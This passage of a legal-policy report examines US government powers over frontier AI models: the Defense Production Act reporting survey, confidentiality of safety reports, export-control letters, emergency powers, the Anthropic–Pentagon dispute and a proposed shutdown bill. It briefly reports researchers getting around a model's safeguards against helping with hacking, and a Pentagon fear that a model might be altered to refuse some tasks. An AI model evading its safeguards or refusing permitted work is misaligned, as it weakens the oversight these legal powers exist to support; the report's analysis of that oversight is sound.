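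Under a mandatory survey, BIS could have rejected those answers as inadequate, since promising a customer secrecy doesn't excuse a company from answering. Commerce accepted them because it had enough information to describe the shortage, and compelling the most important foreign chip makers would have caused friction with two allies. For similar reasons, BIS might have accepted a survey that an AI developer had mostly completed, leaving out its most sensitive test results. If the other answers were satisfactory, BIS might not have thought the missing results were worth a lawsuit.

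### Who answered the January 2024 survey

BIS did not publish a list of the companies it surveyed in January 2024, but they almost certainly included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Associated Press article *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) did not name any companies that received the survey. It quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar." The survey could show officials whether a company had tested its model, but it did not set a safety standard.

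Nine months later, in a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary on October 30, 2024, the White House gave the clearest official statement about the answers. It said that developers of the most powerful systems had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. So at least some companies answered and covered the main subjects of the order.

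The White House did not say that every recipient had answered, or that the answers were complete. No company has publicly said that it refused, and no official has accused one of refusing. In its September 2024 proposal for a permanent reporting rule, BIS described the survey without complaining about missing responses. It would have had good reason to mention a refusal, because that would have shown why the rule was needed.

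Partial answers are harder to rule out. Boak noted that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. One developer could have sent BIS a detailed account of its biological weapons tests while another sent a page of conclusions, and both could have said they had answered. BIS could have sent the shorter response back to be completed, but that exchange would have been confidential.

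The likely recipients had also made promises to the White House in 2023 and might well have answered a voluntary request. Their compliance is therefore little evidence of whether the threat of a fine, a court order or prison would have made a developer report a result it wanted to keep secret.

### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, in an order that rescinded dozens of Biden's directives. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

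BIS ran out of time to finish its rule. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, which left 101 days before the change of president. In that time BIS would have had to consider the changes that companies and trade groups wanted and send a final version through White House review. It did not issue a final rule then and has not issued one since. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but a proposed rule does not bind anyone.

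A final rule would have been harder to remove. It would have rested on section 705 and become part of the Code of Federal Regulations, so revoking the 2023 order would not have repealed it. Companies would still have owed quarterly reports until BIS suspended or repealed the rule or Congress overturned it. Any of this could have happened fairly quickly, and the new administration could have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime. But companies that stopped reporting would have had to trust that nobody would prosecute them.

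The January 2024 survey drew its legal force from section 705 and Part 702 of the BIS regulations, neither of which Trump revoked. A company that had never answered the survey would therefore still, on paper, have been in breach of section 702.4 on January 21, 2025. BIS could have sent the company a subpoena that day, but it would have been enforcing a demand the new president had just disowned.

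For the same reason, the revocation did not invalidate the answers BIS already held. Neither of Trump's two orders required BIS to return or destroy them, and the confidentiality provision in section 705(d) still covers them. BIS has not said publicly whether it kept them, analyzed them or passed them to another agency.

### Whether prosecutors could still charge an old refusal

The savings clause in section 706(b) of the DPA preserves prosecutions for earlier offenses. It covers prosecutions begun "theretofore or thereafter," in the U.S. Code's wording, so the government does not need to have filed charges before the authority ended.

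A company that refused the January 2024 survey could argue that the clause does not help prosecutors, because the 2023 order cited the DPA alongside the president's other powers and so was not simply an order "issued thereunder." That argument would probably fail. Prosecutors also might not need the clause, because the crime would be a willful failure to comply with Part 702, which is still in force.

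The offense would also have been complete once the deadline passed, so the government's later loss of interest would not have undone it. A jury might still have questioned why the Justice Department was prosecuting someone for withholding a report that the president no longer wanted.

The main limit on prosecution is time. Prosecutors generally have five years to file a charge, so if the answers were due at the end of February 2024, they would have until the end of February 2029. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, which would leave a new attorney general less than six weeks to file.

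Few companies could have violated the duty to report, because it applied only to those that received the survey and ended once they had answered it.

Section 706(b) also preserves civil suits, but a court order to produce the old report would be harder to justify than a prosecution, because in 2027 BIS would have trouble explaining why it needed a developer's training plans from January 2024 to administer the act. Sending a new survey would work better.

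### When the DPA expires

BIS can send a new survey only while section 705 of the DPA is in force, and Congress keeps extending it a few months at a time. The DPA expired on September 30, 2025, when funding for much of the government also lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025) lists an extension of the DPA among the provisions of the funding law that Trump signed on November 12, which ended the shutdown. By then the DPA had been out of force for about six weeks.

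The stopgap that set the current expiry date of December 11, 2026, passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, Smith reported. Congress attached the extension to a spending bill both times, so a fight over unrelated spending can cause the DPA to lapse.

As of December 5, 2026, the DPA is in force but due to expire in six days. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, describes another stopgap spending bill as the most likely outcome. The White House has reportedly suggested that it run until March 31, while some Democrats want it to end in February. Senator Mike Rounds, who objected to the AI reporting duties in 2024, said that nobody was talking about finishing the full-year spending bills. A new stopgap would extend the DPA only if Congress included the extension again.

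If Congress let the act expire on December 11, the conflict between the expiry clause and the two extra years in section 705(a) would matter. Read literally, section 705(a) would let the president demand information until December 11, 2028, almost six weeks before the next presidential term begins.

The government's best argument is that the words "for a period of two years thereafter" would have no effect if the power expired with the rest of the act, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute useless. A company would answer that Congress exempted other sections from expiry by name and has reset the expiry date dozens of times without exempting section 705.

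Both provisions would have some effect if the extra years were read as time for officials to finish investigating what companies did while the act was in force. That would fit the price-control cases of the 1950s, when inspectors were still examining dealers' records after the controls had ended. This reading would not help BIS much with a new survey of AI developers, because the survey must serve the administration of the act, and little of the act would be left to administer. One of the sections that survive expiry covers reviews of foreign investment, but a question about a model's ability to design pathogens has little to do with those reviews.

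A judge might accept the government's broader reading when enforcing a subpoena. A criminal court would be less likely to, because courts generally resolve real doubt about what a criminal law covers in the defendant's favor. A developer that refused a survey sent after a lapse would therefore face some risk of a court order but a smaller risk of conviction. The savings clause would not change this, because it covers only offenses committed before the authority ended.

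The 2025 lapse led to no known ruling on any of this. It was too short, since a company that received a survey in October could have waited until Congress renewed the act in November.

### How a later president could revive the demand

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still uses its power to require survey responses. In 2026 its *Industrial Base Surveys* page carried instructions for a mandatory survey on drug ingredients. In a 2025 notice about renewing its standing approval for such surveys, BIS described the respondent's obligation as "Mandatory" and cited section 705.

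If Congress keeps the act in force, a later president could therefore bring back the demand without new legislation or a new executive order. An order would still be useful because it would signal to BIS that AI was a priority, and it could set new thresholds and settle the doubt about whether BIS may issue subpoenas for its surveys.

BIS sent the first survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. A second could be quicker because BIS already has a questionnaire, though it would need to update the questions. Red-team testing has changed a great deal since 2024, and BIS would now want to ask about systems that work as agents for hours at a time.

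A rule requiring regular reports would take longer, but less time than most federal rules. Section 709 of the DPA exempts the act's regulations from the usual rulemaking statute and requires only 30 days for public comment. In urgent circumstances, officials can issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterward. In 2024, BIS took the slower course and published a proposal for comment first.

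Developers would also have more to report if the survey were revived. The first survey mostly concerned plans, because few if any models had yet crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with several times that many operations. The same threshold would now cover models already in public use, and developers would have far more test results to submit or withhold.

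The main legal risk is that Congress narrows section 705 before the next survey. A pending House bill would narrow it. The next survey might reach companies that had made no promises to the White House. If one of them refused to answer, BIS would have to decide whether to ask the Justice Department to go to court, with no recent case to follow.

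## What could be done with a report once it was filed

A truthful answer could have been harder for the government to handle than a refusal. If a developer had told BIS in 2024 that its newest model substantially helped novices grow a dangerous pathogen, BIS could have asked for details and probably passed the report to other agencies. But no rule specified what counted as a dangerous result or what officials should do about one, and the DPA's confidentiality provision limited whom they could tell.

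### What BIS planned to do with the answers

BIS gave its fullest account of why it wanted the reports in the Federal Register in September 2024. It said they would help the government decide:

- whether it needed to stimulate the development of large models, or support particular types;
- how far the defense industry could rely on a given model, judging by how the developer had trained and tested it;
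- which models were secure enough to build into products essential to national defense;
- whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract dangerous abilities that developers had found, or to ensure safeguards against theft and misuse.

Officials could have used a report to decide what the government would buy, fund or prepare for. After the pathogen report, they could have recommended spending on vaccines or detection equipment, perhaps with Title III money. The Pentagon could have declined to buy the model, but it might have had no reason to, since a model that is dangerously good at biology can still plan supply routes reliably.

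The law firm Steptoe concluded in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* that the proposed rule would let BIS collect data but not order a company to take any particular measures. It added that companies might review their practices anyway, because their answers could influence later policy.

Officials described more ambitious uses for the reports. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it," according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. In its September press release, BIS called the information vital for ensuring that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability." Neither the order nor the proposed rule set such standards.

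### No definition of a dangerous result

The computing thresholds in the executive order and the proposed BIS rule determined only who had to report. Neither document set a level of danger at which officials had to respond. The proposed rule set deadlines for companies to answer but none for BIS to read the answers.

The developer's alarming result would have confirmed that its model was a dual-use foundation model, since that definition covered models that could substantially help with biological weapons. Under the order, the only consequence was that the developer had to keep reporting.

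A danger threshold would have been hard to write. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives an example in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). A hundred biology experts test a model and find that, on average, it helps them 10 percent more than other methods. Ten of them get 20 percent more help, and another ten get none. A developer could honestly report the average, while a government worried about a single attack would care more about the ten who got the most help. The institute asked BIS to require raw data, including odd results that testers often discard, and anonymized descriptions of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest.

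BIS could still have adopted a crude trigger, such as requiring officials to get an expert opinion within two weeks of any sign that a model gave novices meaningful help with a weapon. A false alarm would have taken a few days of the experts' time.

Quarterly reporting would also have been slow. A developer that answered BIS's questions on May 15 and discovered the pathogen problem on May 16 would have sent its next notice by July 15 and its next answers in mid-August, about three months after the discovery. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to report unforeseen abilities within a week. IAPS suggested that BIS request extra reports between quarters, but BIS would have needed a reason to ask.

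### The secrecy rule

Section 705(d) forbids anyone to publish or disclose information obtained under section 705 if the president deems it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Every answer to a BIS survey qualifies, because BIS deems them all confidential under 15 CFR 702.3, a rule it published in 2015. The only exception is if the president finds that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense," a power that now belongs to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS.

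Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same criminal penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. An official who leaked the pathogen result to a newspaper, or an executive who kept it from BIS, would have risked up to a year in prison.

An official would not have needed a security clearance to read the report, because "confidential" here does not mean classified. The rule restricts what the government does with the information it collects, so it does not stop a developer from publishing its own results.

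### Sharing with other agencies

Section 705(d) does not specify whether giving a report to another agency counts as disclosing it. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, from 1953 to 1992 the section included a paragraph that barred disclosing Office of Price Stabilization records "either to the public or to another Federal agency," with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The government could argue that Congress named other agencies when it wanted to keep records from them, and that the remaining rule does not name them. A company could reply that the old paragraph used "disclosed" for sharing between agencies, so the word should mean the same in the remaining rule.

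The government is probably right that the reports could be shared between agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already carries out many surveys at the request of other agencies. On a form for defense contractors, it promised only that it would not share answers with any "non-government entity," except in aggregate. Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), developers were also to provide their information to "the Federal Government," not just to Commerce.

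BIS could then have asked specialists to check the pathogen result, for example at the AI Safety Institute or the Energy Department. The institute was a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) describes agreements that gave it access to two companies' new models before and after release. The 2023 order had told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

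But BIS did not have to consult either of them. IAPS asked BIS to write criteria for when to share safety-critical information and with whom. IAPS also suggested tagging groups of reports so that particular agencies would receive them for a set period, and eventually making BIS a clearinghouse that sorted reports before passing them on. Without such a system, the response to the pathogen report would have depended on whether someone at BIS saw that it was important and knew whom to call.

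### Briefing Congress

Section 705(d) has not mentioned Congress since 1992, when Congress deleted the paragraph on price records. A congressional committee could probably still have obtained the reports. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee a company's confidential data on its natural gas reserves, because giving the data to Congress did not make it public. The law in that case barred the agency from making trade secrets public, while section 705(d) bars disclosure as well as publication. An administration that wanted to keep a report from Congress could have relied on that difference.

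Section 705(d) could have done little to stop members of Congress from disclosing a report once a committee had it, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a hearing or on the floor. But the committee would first have had to learn that there was a report to request, and neither the order nor the proposed rule required BIS to tell it.

### Public records requests

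A journalist who requested the pathogen report under the Freedom of Information Act would almost certainly have received nothing. In its published answers about chip surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In a letter to the recipients of another survey, BIS wrote that even the fact that a company had taken part was exempt from disclosure.

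A developer's unpublished tests of its own product would probably have qualified as confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

BIS might also have cited exemption 3, which covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. Section 705(d) looks like such a statute, but it is missing from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), which does include a separate DPA provision on foreign investment reviews. The list covers only statutes that courts have accepted, so the omission suggests that BIS had no precedent to cite, but the argument could still have succeeded.

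### Warning the public

The Under Secretary could have named the developer and its model in a public warning only after finding that secrecy harmed the national defense. That finding would have been easy to justify for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since the DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. It would have been harder to justify for a model that was unusually good at defrauding pensioners, for example. Section 702.3 does not require BIS to hear the company's objections first, though a company that learned of the plan in time could have asked a court to block it.

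Even with a strong legal case, the Under Secretary might have hesitated to issue a warning, because attackers would have learned from it which model to use or steal. BIS could have waited until the developer had fixed the problem, or released the conclusion without the details. Officials could also have asked the developer to issue the warning.

A private warning to the people at risk would have raised the same legal problem. If a developer had reported that its model found a serious flaw in hospital software, the government would have wanted to tell the software's maker. Because the maker is outside the government, BIS would have needed a finding from the Under Secretary to share the information. Otherwise, the developer would have had to warn the maker.

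The 2023 order required developers to provide information but did not create a channel for warning the people who needed it. The voluntary system that President Trump set up in June 2026 handles this case better. His order directs agencies to create a clearinghouse to review and share information on vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). But companies choose whether to submit their models for testing, and those that opt out face no penalty, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

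### Statistical surveys and safety oversight

Many of these difficulties arose because BIS was using a survey program that it had built to describe whole industries. One company's bad guess does little harm in such a survey because BIS combines it with hundreds of others. BIS planned to put the answers to its survey of the defense supply chain in a database so that agencies could follow trends and compare companies with the rest of their industry. It told chip companies that estimates were acceptable for many questions and that it would normally release only aggregate data. For its drug-ingredient survey, BIS describes companies' forecasts as speculative and "for aggregate, statistical purposes."

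Safety oversight depends on individual companies' answers. If one developer has a model that can help make a pathogen, officials need to know which model it is and who can use it, which an industry average would not show. Aggregation also protects companies less when there are only a few of them. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, so a public statement that "one developer" had reported such a model would have led people to guess which one, and some would probably have been right.

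BIS usually promises that a company's answers will not affect its eligibility for government funding, but the proposed rule did not repeat this promise. The promise would have been hard to reconcile with BIS's plan to use AI developers' reports to judge which models were secure enough for defense products. A developer that admitted to weak protection of its model weights might have lost military sales.

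A survey can support oversight as well as produce statistics. According to the form for defense contractors, their survey would help the Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency, oversee security at contractors' sites. An AI survey could have served both purposes, but BIS would have had to tell companies so and decide in advance how it would handle a worrying answer.

### Secrecy and pressure to act

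BIS argues that confidentiality encourages companies to supply useful information and makes it more reliable. The trade group SIIA urged BIS to make confidentiality a priority for the AI reports. A developer that expected rivals, plaintiffs' lawyers or foreign spies to read its answers would have written as little as possible. Confidentiality matters even when reporting is mandatory, because a company can describe an ambiguous test result in reassuring terms without lying.

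Because reports would have been secret, people outside the government would not have known to press the developer to fix the model or BIS to act. An official who thought BIS was ignoring a serious danger could not safely have gone to the press, although federal whistleblower law would have protected a complaint to an inspector general. The Future of Life Institute wanted a confidential channel for AI companies' employees to report risks. That would have helped BIS catch a misleading report, but not if BIS had received an accurate report and done nothing.

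The case for secrecy is strongest for test methods, security measures and training plans, and weaker for the fact that BIS had received a dangerous result and what it had done about it. BIS could have promised to publish the number of dangerous results it received and the number it referred to other agencies, after giving developers enough time to fix the problems. Attackers would have learned little from those numbers, and Congress and the public could have seen whether anyone was acting on the reports.

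## What powers the government had to restrict a dangerous model

Suppose that in July 2024 a developer had reported to BIS that its newest model greatly helped novices make a biological weapon, and that it planned to release the model in a month. The reporting duties gave officials no power to stop the release, even through an injunction under section 706 of the DPA. No federal law required a license to release an AI model, so officials would have had to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for some other purpose.

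Officials' chances of restricting a dangerous model depended partly on how the developer planned to release it. If customers were going to use the model over the internet, on servers the developer controlled, an order could still have worked after the launch, because the developer could switch the model off. If the developer planned to publish the model weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, officials had one month to act, because nobody could have recalled the copies after that.

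### Title I of the Defense Production Act

Title I lets the president act whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and he could have signed an order within days. The priorities power would have done little to restrict a dangerous model, since a developer can serve the Pentagon first and the public immediately afterward, and a priority order does not stop anyone from publishing weights.

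The allocation power looks more promising, because the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Under Commerce's Title I regulations, 15 CFR Part 700, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop producing an item. The government has also used allocation to hold back sales. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval.

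However, masks were scarce in April 2020. The regulations reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders cannot meet defense needs, and the statute lets the president control the civilian market for a material only if it is scarce and essential. A dangerous model would not have been scarce, because its developer could easily copy it. Government lawyers might have replied that the statutory limit applies only to materials and that a model on the developer's servers is a service. Even then, the major questions doctrine would have been a serious obstacle to using a supply law to ban a product.

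The government has come close to using Title I on an AI company once, to get broader use of a model rather than to restrict it. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term, and threatened to invoke the DPA if it did not.

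Rozenshtein, a law professor writing the day after the meeting, distinguished two demands Hegseth might have been making. One was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, relying on the word "conditions" in the allocation power. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language somewhat favored the government on this point, though Bullock told him that neither side had "a slam dunk."

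The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. That looks much more like ordering a new product, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could have pointed out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compared the demand to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to support one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a weaker statute than the DPA, but Rozenshtein thought courts might still be reluctant to force a company to build something at odds with its own product.

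The same distinction helps with the dangerous model of 2024. An order to sell it only to vetted laboratories would have changed the terms of sale, so the government could have used its better argument. An order to retrain the model to remove its knowledge of biology would have faced the objections to forced retraining. An order to withhold it from everyone would have required the company to supply nothing, which is hard to call an allocation.

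Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on February 26. There is no sign that the Pentagon ever issued a Title I order, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

### Refusing to buy

The Pentagon instead used its powers under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. According to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

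Two courts then ruled differently on two versions of the label. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the version under the 2018 law by 2 to 1. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

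On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon did not get its terms, and Anthropic has lost the Pentagon's business for now.

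Purchasing power would have been a weak response to the biological weapons report. Agencies could have immediately refused to buy the model with hardly any legal risk, but the developer could still have released it to the public the same day. A company that wanted federal contracts might have held the model back to avoid losing them. The supply chain label also concerns danger to the government's own systems, not to the public.

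### Export controls

BIS, which would have received the developer's report, also runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, so it could have used the report without passing it to another agency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes these controls. In July 2024 no entry on the control list covered model weights. The Biden administration added one in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it a few months later.

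BIS can require a license for a particular export without a list entry, by writing privately to the company. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rule. BIS has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the 2018 act allows such a letter for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. One section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.4, specifically covers chemical and biological weapons. Of the powers available in 2024, such a letter best suited a report showing that a model was dangerous, and the developer's own test results would have been good evidence of the risk. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for ignoring a survey.

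Such a letter can work quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received one from Commerce ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

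News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. The letter did not mention that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable from helping with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the method exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

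Commerce let a group of American organizations use Mythos again on June 26, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on July 1. Anthropic had owed the government no reports on its models, but in return it agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

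The legal basis was weaker than the result suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is the 2018 act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. The second is a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which Commerce had stretched to cover every foreigner in the world. BIS had also said in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software remotely is not an export.

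Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. A user who only reads a model's answers never sees its weights or source code, so the company has not released its technology to that user. Commerce's best reply is probably that someone could use distillation, which means training a copycat model on huge numbers of the model's answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national compiled software as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the software. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), was more sympathetic to the government. He called its legal framework at least plausible on its face and noted that answers which help someone build a controlled weapon might themselves count as controlled technology.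 An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but Anthropic itself negotiated.

A letter sent to the 2024 developer in mid-July would probably have stopped a normal August launch on its own servers, but not necessarily every launch. Anthropic had hours to find a way to check nationality, while this developer would have had a month and could have prepared a release for verified Americans only. Export law does not cover an American who wants to make a pathogen at home.

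Published weights would have been harder to restrict, because the regulations do not apply to software and technology that a company has made freely available to the public. BIS could have argued that its letter arrived while the weights were still secret, so the developer needed a license to post them where foreigners could download them. The developer would have answered that posting them for everyone takes them outside the rules. A court might have accepted either argument, but its decision would have made a difference only if it came before the release date.

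### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 would have let President Biden act the day he read the report. He would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat coming wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and foreign terrorists with access to the model would probably have qualified. He could then have blocked transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, such as a foreign customer's subscription. An aggressive lawyer might have argued that this also covers a developer with foreign investors. The maximum prison term is again 20 years.

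An IEEPA order has much the same gap as an export control letter, because a sale by an American company to an American customer normally involves no foreign interest. Congress has also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the export of "informational materials," an exception that export controls lack. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A developer would have argued that the exception covered its model's answers because they are almost entirely information.

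The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling would weaken the government's position less than it might seem, because IEEPA explicitly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions.

### Secrecy and weapons laws

If the developer had reported that its model could design a nuclear weapon, officials would have had a much stronger law to use. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone outside the government. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to stop its disclosure. The government did this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article within weeks, but the government dropped the case about six months later because other people had published similar material.

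Biology has no equivalent. A president can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. He could therefore have classified a government laboratory's tests of the model, but not the model itself. The criminal laws on biological weapons come closer, and one of them lets the government seek an injunction against someone preparing to make such a weapon. They apply to people who develop a pathogen for use as a weapon or knowingly help an organization to do so. Another law makes it a crime to teach people to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. A developer that released a dangerous model for profit, hoping nobody would misuse it, would have had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

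A model's answers about pathogens are also harder to separate from ordinary science than a bomb design is. Much of what a novice needs to know is in published papers, and a model's contribution may be patient help with troubleshooting. A secrecy law that covered this advice would probably also cover a great deal of medical research.

### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a federal court to stop a company that is engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, or is about to be, so it could have gone to court before a model's release. To call the release unfair, the FTC would have had to show that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the release's benefits did not outweigh it. The victims of an attack using the model could not have avoided the injury, but most of them would never have been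 the company's customers, and the injury would have depended on a criminal choosing to use the model. A judge might have accepted the argument for a model that plainly helped terrorists, though nobody had tried it.

Deception would have been easier to prove. If the developer had told BIS that the model greatly helped novices while its website called the model safe, the FTC could have compared the two statements, assuming BIS could share the report. But the developer could have fixed this by removing the word "safe" or adding a warning, and then released the model.

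The president also could not freely dismiss the FTC's commissioners in 2024, so the White House could have asked the agency to sue but could not count on a lawsuit within a month.

### Requests backed by threats

Officials would almost certainly have started by phoning the developer and asking it to delay, which required no legal authority. Most of the leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would take safety seriously. The Constitution limits how much pressure officials can apply. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided in May 2024, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress speech. A developer could have relied on that ruling only if it had persuaded a court that the officials were targeting its speech rather than a dangerous capability.

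The voluntary review that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026 shows how a request works when it is backed by a threat. Executive Order 14409 asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the request covered. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by citing the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, but no particular statute. Just Security argued that the order could not have created a licensing requirement unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one.

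Ten days later Commerce shut down Fable and Mythos. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8.

The administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary review in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, a policy analyst at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without authority from Congress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026; *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). The right-leaning Foundation for American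 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the review an involuntary preapproval regime in June.

The effect can fairly be called licensing, but OpenAI could legally have refused and launched as planned. Neither side wanted to reach the point where Commerce had to decide whether to send OpenAI the kind of letter it had sent Anthropic, and OpenAI had to decide whether to challenge that letter in court.

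Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools if companies do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On December 3 the task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

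| Government action in 2026 | Legal power behind it | Could the company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions | Title I, threatened but not used | Yes, until an order arrived |
| Supply chain risk label | Federal purchasing law | The label needed no consent |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | No, unless a court set the letter aside |
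| Pre-release review and the unpublished framework | The president's authority over his own agencies, plus the company's consent | Yes |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None beyond the power to ask | Yes |
| Emil Michael's warning | Export controls, threatened | Yes, until a letter arrived |
| Accord with the task force | None, since it is nonbinding | Yes |

### The bill to let Homeland Security order shutdowns

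The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced in July 2026, would give the government explicit power to shut down AI models. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models and cut off individual users. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

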